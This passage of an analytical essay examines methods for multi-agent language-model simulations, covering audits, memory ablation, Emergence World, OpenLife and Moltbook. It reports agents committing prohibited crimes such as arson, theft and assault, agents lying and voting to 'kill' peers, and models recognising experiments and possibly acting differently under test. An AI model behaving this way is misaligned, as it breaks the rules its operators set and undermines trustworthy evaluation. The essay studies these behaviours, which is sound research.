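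The headline figure comes mostly from the last three principles. If these were independent, about 94% of studies would fail at least one of them. Language models also judged whether studies met the minimal control principle, and they disagreed widely. GPT-5.6 Terra passed 28.0% of the studies and Gemini 3.7 Flash passed 73.1%. The models agreed only moderately with human judges on a sample of 33 simulations. The audit is therefore better evidence that problems are common than of exactly how common they are.

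The standard for the memory principle is low. A repeated game with a memory window of one round would meet it, so the 83.5% figure doesn't show whether the memories were long enough or affected the outcome. A version without memory fails the standard by design, but it can still be a useful control.

### How often models name the experiment

To test unawareness, the auditors showed six recent models the instructions from each study and asked them to infer its purpose. The models succeeded in 65.2% of cases. The rate was highest for well-known games, including those that researchers often use to study memory.

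| Type of simulation | Purpose recognised |
|---|---|
| Bargaining games | 95.2% |
| Public goods and shared resources | 91.2% |
| Cooperation, reciprocity and trust | 77.1% |
| Opinion change | 65.6% |
| Coordination games | 63.3% |
| Markets and prices | 62.2% |
| Open-ended societies | 25.0% |

In the pilot review, older models recognised the experiment's purpose in 50.8% of cases. The auditors conclude that the problem grows as models become more capable. This is plausible, but part of the rise may come from the different selection of studies, since the pilot covered 39 papers and the full audit covered 576 studies.

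Removing memory could make an experiment easier to recognise. A prompt labelled as round 40 of a repeated game but showing no earlier rounds looks artificial, and a model may respond differently to a prompt that looks like a test. An experimenter could ask the model the auditors' question in separate calls, with and without the earlier rounds in the prompt, and compare the answers.

Recognition matters only if it changes what agents do, and the evidence for such a change is less clear than the evidence that agents recognise the experiment. The auditors reran five published simulations after correcting the faults they found. In one, which simulated the spread of fake news, the prompt had told agents to show confirmation bias. When the auditors deleted that instruction, the share of agents who believed the news at the end fell from 56.1% to 32.8%. This shows the effect of steering, since the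 prompt had asked for the behaviour that the original study reported. One of the five results appeared under both the original and the corrected design: a network in which a few agents collect many friends.

The auditors' most direct test of recognition used three agents that could be friends or enemies. In balance theory, some combinations are stable, or "balanced", such as two friends with a common enemy. When the researchers told the agents about all the relationships, 60.7% of the final combinations were balanced, compared with 34.4% in the fully corrected version. When the auditors made each correction separately, the one intended to prevent recognition lowered the share of balanced combinations by 26 percentage points.

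That correction replaced the stated relationships with a group conversation, from which each agent had to infer how the other two felt about each other. This hid the theory, but it also hid facts that an agent needs to take sides. In TRAILS's terms, the auditors changed the situation as well as its description, so the drop may be due as much to the missing information as to agents no longer recognising the experiment. A cleaner test would keep all the facts and disguise the experiment, for instance by asking about business partners in a story that doesn't mention friends or enemies. It would then check that models no longer name the theory.

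An experimenter could test memory the same way, by running a cooperation game in a familiar and a disguised version, each with and without a record of past rounds. If the record has the same effect in both versions, recognising the game probably does not explain the effect.

*The PIMMUR Principles* also suggests using models trained only on historical text, such as Talkie-13B, whose training data should contain nothing about social experiments devised later. If a population of such agents settled on one letter when given a record of past meetings, but not when given no record, nobody could attribute the convention to training on papers about the naming game.

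## From simulated agents to deployed agents and people

Researchers use simulated populations to argue that deployed AI agents will behave the same way, or that people will. These conclusions need different evidence. A deployed agent may run on the tested model but have a different memory system and different partners. People can play the same game under the same rules, but they do not run on a language model.

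| What must carry over | To deployed agents | To people |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Often the same or a close relative, until the company replaces it | Entirely different |
| Memory | Files, summaries and searches instead of a fixed window | Nobody can delete it |
| Timing | Irregular, and often set off by other agents | Similar in a laboratory, but daily life has no rounds |
| Incentives | Tasks and budgets instead of points | Money, reputation, habit and fatigue |
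| Partners | Other models, other companies' agents and humans | Varied individuals instead of copies |

Part of a result can carry over even when conditions differ, if the researcher knows what the effect depends on. Suppose that lengthening memory changes cooperation by $\Delta_z$ when an agent's partners are of type *z*. The average effect in the real setting is then

$$\Delta_{\text{real}} = \sum_z P_{\text{real}}(z)\,\Delta_z$$

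where $P_{\text{real}}(z)$ is the share of partners of that type. In an invented example, a long memory lowers cooperation by 30 percentage points with partners that sometimes defect and has no effect with partners that never do. A simulation with only the second type would show no effect. If 40% of partners in a deployment sometimes defect, the effect there would be −12 points. The formula requires a measured effect for every type of partner, and it fails if memory itself changes how partners behave.

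### Memory files and irregular hours

Few agents in long-term use resemble the "no memory" condition. Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026) describes AI Village, where the non-profit AI Digest has run a group of agents for more than a year. Each of the 15 agents has its own computer and shares a group chat with the others. After every session, each agent summarises what happened and adds the summary to a text file. According to co-founder Adam Binksmith, the agents keep track of different things.

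Unlike a sliding window, a summary may keep something from the first day and omit something from yesterday. Two agents can also store different records of the same session. Results from an experiment that compares windows of 2 and 80 rounds therefore can't be used to predict how an agent that relies on summaries would behave after 80 sessions.

Randomised turn order has no exact counterpart among deployed agents either. They may run at set intervals, when a message arrives or when a user gives them a task. This resembles the schedule in which simulated agents act at independent random times, but deployed agents' timings aren't independent, because one agent's message can trigger another agent.

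The experiments can still show what a design choice does. An engineer whose agents compete for a shared resource can decide whether the software collects their requests or handles them one at a time. The dining philosophers tests show that this choice can have a large effect, and that the effect differs between models. To check the effect in a real system, the engineer could randomly assign separate groups of agents to one schedule or the other. Mixing schedules within a group would be less informative, since agents under one schedule would affect those under the other.

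### Five towns with different models

The start-up Emergence AI built a simulation closer to long-term deployment. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five simulated towns of ten agents each, which ran for 15 days. An agent that ran out of energy died. The agents had more than 120 tools and could talk, trade, publish blogs and vote on laws. They could also punch one another, steal credits and set fire to buildings, although the rules prohibited all three.

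Four of the towns each used a different model for all their agents, and the fifth used a mixture of those four models. Roles, rules, tools and starting resources were the same in all five towns. The crime totals for Gemini and Grok in the table come from the news site SAN.

| Model | Alive at the end | Crimes | Articles added to the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 32 |
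| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 683 | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | 183 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | Few | 0 |
| Mixture | 3 of 10 | 237 | 15 |

Differences this large are good evidence that the choice of model mattered. Akkil and colleagues ran each version several times and found the same broad outcome, but they report numbers from only one run per town. They also chose cheaper models instead of each company's strongest.

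Every town in the experiment had memory and the same schedule, so the experiment cannot measure the effect of either. Changing the model also changed what the agents remembered, because they wrote their own diaries and long-term memories. The researchers left the context window at each company's default. In the mixed town, the two Claude agents took 8,168 actions and the three Grok agents took 2,277. The average Claude agent therefore took more than five times as many actions as the average Grok agent, perhaps partly because the Grok agents died earlier.

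The timing of events is indirect evidence that neither the violence in the Grok town nor the lawmaking in the Claude town needed a long memory to start, though a long memory may have helped sustain them. All the agents started with empty memories. In the Grok town, the first punch came within hours, and the victim hit back within the same minute. In the Claude town, the agents passed twelve measures on the first day. This timing also counts against an explanation that Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* attributes to the project's researchers, that the models turned to crime because they had ample time to develop distinct traits.

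If memories of earlier crimes led to more crimes, the crime rate should have risen over time, unless something else kept it down. SAN describes an "exponential spike" in the Gemini town, but Akkil and colleagues describe almost linear growth. A rougher count, in which a language model also flagged failed attempts and mentions of crimes, averaged 37 a day over the first eight days and 80 a day over the last nine. Crime may have accelerated somewhat, but these figures don't show an exponential rise.

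The prompts also encouraged conflict. Agents had a need for "influence", which they could satisfy by asserting dominance physically, although the prompt also described violence as criminal. The "conflict mediator" had instructions to create productive conflict, including through physical confrontation. Every town had the same instructions, so the instructions alone cannot explain the differences between towns. But they make the number of crimes a poor forecast for agents in an office, whose instructions give them no reason to be violent.

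### Bad company or a burned house

Akkil and colleagues argue that agents adopt the norms of those around them, an effect the researchers call normative drift. Crimes made up 4.6% of Grok agents' actions in their own town and 0.4% in the mixed town. For Claude agents, the rate rose from zero to 0.04%.

The Grok comparison mixes the effect of the other agents in the town with the effect of roles. Grok agents filled all ten roles in the all-Grok town, including the conflict mediator, but only three in the mixed town, where a Gemini agent was the mediator. Akkil and colleagues compare one role directly: the "risk researcher" committed crimes in 3.6% of its actions as a Grok agent in the all-Grok town and 0.07% as a Claude agent in the mixed town. This is evidence that the model affects behavior in that role, but it does not separate the two effects for Grok. Repeating the mixed town with the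 models rotated through the roles would separate them, just as rotating the turn order separates the effect of an agent from that of its position.

The increase among Claude agents rests on three offences, all by the risk researcher, Kade. A Gemini agent called Flora had burned down Kade's home and the library twice. Kade then threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. In the Claude town, Kade had taken 1,826 actions without an offence. If offences occur independently at the mixed town's rate of three in 4,122 actions, Kade would have committed none in the Claude town about 26% of the time by chance. The other nine agents in the Claude town also committed no crimes, which makes chance a less convincing explanation. However, Kade's retaliation doesn't imply that its norms changed, since nobody in the Claude town burned down its home.

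Kade's threat listed the earlier fires, so Kade evidently had some record of them. An experimenter could restore the town to the moment before the threat and rerun the next day many times, deleting the fires from Kade's memory in only some of the runs. If Kade stole equally often with and without the deletion, the remembered fires would not explain the thefts. The experimenter would also have to edit the town's daily newspaper and the other agents' messages, because Kade could learn about the fires again from them.

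Some accounts of the experiment give memory a role that nobody tested. SAN reports that Flora and another Gemini agent, Mira, had labelled each other romantic partners, that their memory logs became linked as a result, and that they then reinforced each other's negative behaviour. To test this, the researchers would need to rerun the town with the two agents still labelled as partners but without shared memories.

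Akkil also told Shaastra that an agent that receives a hug tends to hug others in the next hour, and that crimes spread in the same way. This could be imitation, but agents can only hug others in the same place, and an agent that has just received a hug has company and so more opportunity to hug. A fair comparison would use agents in equally crowded places that received no hug.

Swapping memories between towns would help separate the effects of the model from those of its history. The experimenter could save the Claude and Grok towns after two days, then continue each town twice, once with its own model and once with the other. If the model caused the violence, Grok agents would resume fighting even with the Claude agents' peaceful memories, but if the history caused it, Claude agents would start fighting once they had the Grok agents' memories. The town and its buildings would have to be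 in the same condition in all four versions. According to Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, the platform already allows controlled changes to other parts of the design, such as roles and governance.

The company released results from a second experiment in September 2026. In *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, Barkley (2026) reports that seven identical worlds ran for 16 days and faced shocks such as phishing attacks and misinformation. Agents accepted false information without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent. Measuring the effect of the shocks would require matching worlds without them, because agents in the first experiment had also lied and proposed removing one another.

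### Agents on the open internet

In *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026), six agents used the real internet rather than a simulated town for about twelve weeks. They posted on social media, wrote essays and tried to earn money. Each agent had a memory graph linking facts and events, and a set of files describing its identity and how it should act. The program inserted these files into the prompt whenever the agent woke.

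Masumori and colleagues changed the system while it ran. In late April, they removed an instruction not to pursue self-preservation or acquire resources, and told the agents they were "artificial life". They also merged each agent's conversations into one record, so that the agent could carry information between channels. In May they gave each agent an income of $15 a day, and they later reworked the information the agents received.

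Unprompted messages became much more common after the first changes. The merged record may have contributed, but so may the new identity, and Masumori and colleagues accept that they cannot cleanly separate spontaneous development from their own reframing of the agents. Separating the effects of the record and the identity would take four versions of the system, with only one or two of the six agents in each, and the agents would still talk to one another.

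The measure also depends on how busy the chat is. The researchers counted a message as spontaneous if nobody else had written in the previous 15 minutes. If others' messages arrive at random at a rate of λ per hour, the chance of such a gap is $e^{-\lambda/4}$. That is about 14% at eight messages an hour and 61% at two, even if the agents behave the same way. After the daily income began, the total number of messages fell, which may partly explain why the spontaneous share stayed high.

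OpenLife also shows why timing is hard to isolate in deployed agents. At first, the program woke one agent every five minutes, including overnight, and each waking cost a few cents of its budget. After the researchers lengthened the interval, the agent named itself sami and rewrote the description of its identity. It was now waking less often and spending money more slowly, and either change, or neither, may have influenced what it did. Later the agents could set the interval themselves, which made the schedule partly a result of their behaviour.

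The evidence that the agents grew apart is stronger. In early April, the agents' self-directed output was hard to tell apart by topic or wording, but by mid-May each agent's output was much more distinctive. The agents ran on different models from the start, so that alone probably doesn't explain the change. Their different memories are a plausible cause, and so are the changes to the software. Two of the agents, sami and uro, ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the researchers could swap their files and memory graphs to see whether their interests switch too.

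Deployed agents also meet strangers who may deceive them. The agent liv accepted an access key from an unsolicited email and used it before checking the sender. Afterwards, the agents began recording a trust level for each contact. Experiments in which all partners are copies with the same instructions give little indication of how useful such a record is.

### What data from Moltbook can show

Far more agents interact on Moltbook, a forum modelled on Reddit that opened to AI agents in January 2026. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) analyses its first eight months, with more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. Their activity had many of the statistical regularities of human communities, along with some distinctive patterns. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month. The agents responded strongly to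 social rewards, converged on the norms of particular communities and enforced them.

This resembles the conventions in naming games, but the data do not show what produced it. An agent may remember what earned votes, copy the posts it sees or follow instructions from its owner. Agents built on the same model may also write alike without influencing one another. In the letter game, by contrast, the experimenter knows exactly what each agent has read.

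Whether humans take part in Moltbook is disputed. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes it as a society of more than two million registered agents with no human participants. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* mentions continuing debates about verification and human presence, and *Let There Be Claws* (2026) warns that the platform's novelty and speed raise questions about validity. If a person directs an agent from day to day, the continuity in its posts may come from that person's memory.

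An operator could still run a small memory experiment by clearing the files of a random half of its own agents. This would show how memory affects individual agents in the existing community, but not what the community would become if no agent remembered anything.

*The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding that the top 10% of posts on Moltbook received 96.64% of all upvotes. Some posts may get more upvotes because they are better, and others because agents happen to see them first and early upvotes attract more. Moltbook could measure the effect of being seen early by showing new posts to each agent in a separately randomised order.

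### Limiting what people can use

Experimenters can limit people's use of memory by changing their partners every round. Eight people playing in pairs can play seven rounds without repeating a partner, and 24 people can play 23. In longer games, partners must repeat, so the experimenter has to keep them anonymous, as Ma and colleagues did with their students.

Changing partners removes direct retaliation, but earlier rounds can still influence later ones. If Ana defects against Ben, Ben may defect against Carla, who may then defect against Ana.

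Hiding partners' choices until after the last round removes more, because players can remember their own moves but can't respond to anyone else's. The closest human equivalent to an agent with no memory would be a new person in each position every round, which would take 1,200 people for 24 positions and 50 rounds. The experimenter could give some newcomers a true record of their predecessors' rounds. Giving them an invented record, as in memory sanitisation, would mean deceiving them, which many experimental economists reject.

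An experimenter also cannot restart the same people from the same state. Instead, the experimenter can randomly assign many independent groups to different conditions and treat each group as one observation. Suppose cooperation varies between groups with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Each condition would then need about 63 groups for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between conditions. With eight people per group, two conditions would need about 1,000 people.

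Turn order is much easier to test with people, who can act simultaneously, in a fixed order or in a random order. A researcher studying how turn order affects people therefore has less reason to rely on a simulation.

A comparison between agents and people should cover the effect of the intervention as well as the baseline. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the students in Ma and colleagues' study mostly defected when they had no record of their partner's moves, whereas the language models in *The Memory Curse* mostly cooperated when they had no memory and chose without written reasoning. The payoffs and procedures differed, so this is not a direct test. But agents that behave like people when they have memory could still respond quite differently when it is removed.

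### The dispute over simulated people

Supporters of simulation value being able to rerun a society. Stanford's business school describes a simulation by Shirani and Bayati with 20,000 agents based on US census data. They placed the agents at random on a network of real Twitter users and ran 30 rounds, each representing one day. "You can live the life twice," Bayati says of the method. An experimenter can give the same population a long memory in one run and no memory in another.

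Rerunning the simulation with a change shows what the simulated population would have done. The result applies to people only if they would respond to the change in a similar way, and giving the agents realistic ages, jobs and connections does not guarantee that.

Companies already sell such forecasts. James He, a co-founder of the London company Artificial Societies, told Shaastra that language models learn from the internet, where people interact differently than they do in person. The company therefore models group trends instead of relying entirely on the agents' interactions to produce them. This may improve a forecast, but it makes memory ablation less useful. If the software sets the group's direction, removing the agents' memories may change little, even where memory matters among real people.

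Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell (2025), in *Too Human to Model*, object to using language-model agents to explain social patterns. They imagine rebuilding the Bass model, which describes how a new product spreads. In the original model, the share of people who adopt the product in a given period is

$$f(t) = [\,p + q\,F(t)\,]\,[\,1-F(t)\,]$$

where *F* is the share who have already adopted it, *p* the influence of advertising and *q* the influence of other people. With *p* = 0.01, *q* = 0.15 and *F* = 0.2, 3.2% of the population adopts the product in the next period. Setting *q* to zero removes social influence completely and lowers this to 0.8%.

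A version with language-model agents has no such switch, because the agents influence each other through conversation. Time is also a problem, because a step in the Bass model often stands for a year, whereas a conversation takes minutes. If two agents talk once per simulated year, that one exchange has to represent everything they would have said to each other in that year. The modeller must also limit the length of the conversation and keep the agents on the subject.

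Zeng and colleagues point out that the modeller has to build a memory system and tell the agents to use it in their decisions. An ablation then measures what this system contributes, and the system may have little in common with how people remember a year of conversations. Giving the agents explicit rules would make the model easier to interpret, but the agents would then have no need to converse.

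These objections are strongest for simulations of long social processes. In a repeated laboratory game, a round can be the same event for an agent and a person, so a memory of five rounds at least has a clear meaning for both. Zeng and colleagues' argument is also a thought experiment and does not show how inaccurate a carefully tested simulation would be.

They consider language-model agents best suited to studies where the meaning of language is central, interactions take place in natural time, roles stay stable and the researcher is not mainly interested in the collective pattern. The last condition excludes most of the experiments on conventions, cooperation and deadlock if they are meant to explain human society. It is not an objection to using these experiments to study AI agents, because the agents' prompts and memory files are part of what the researcher wants to understand.
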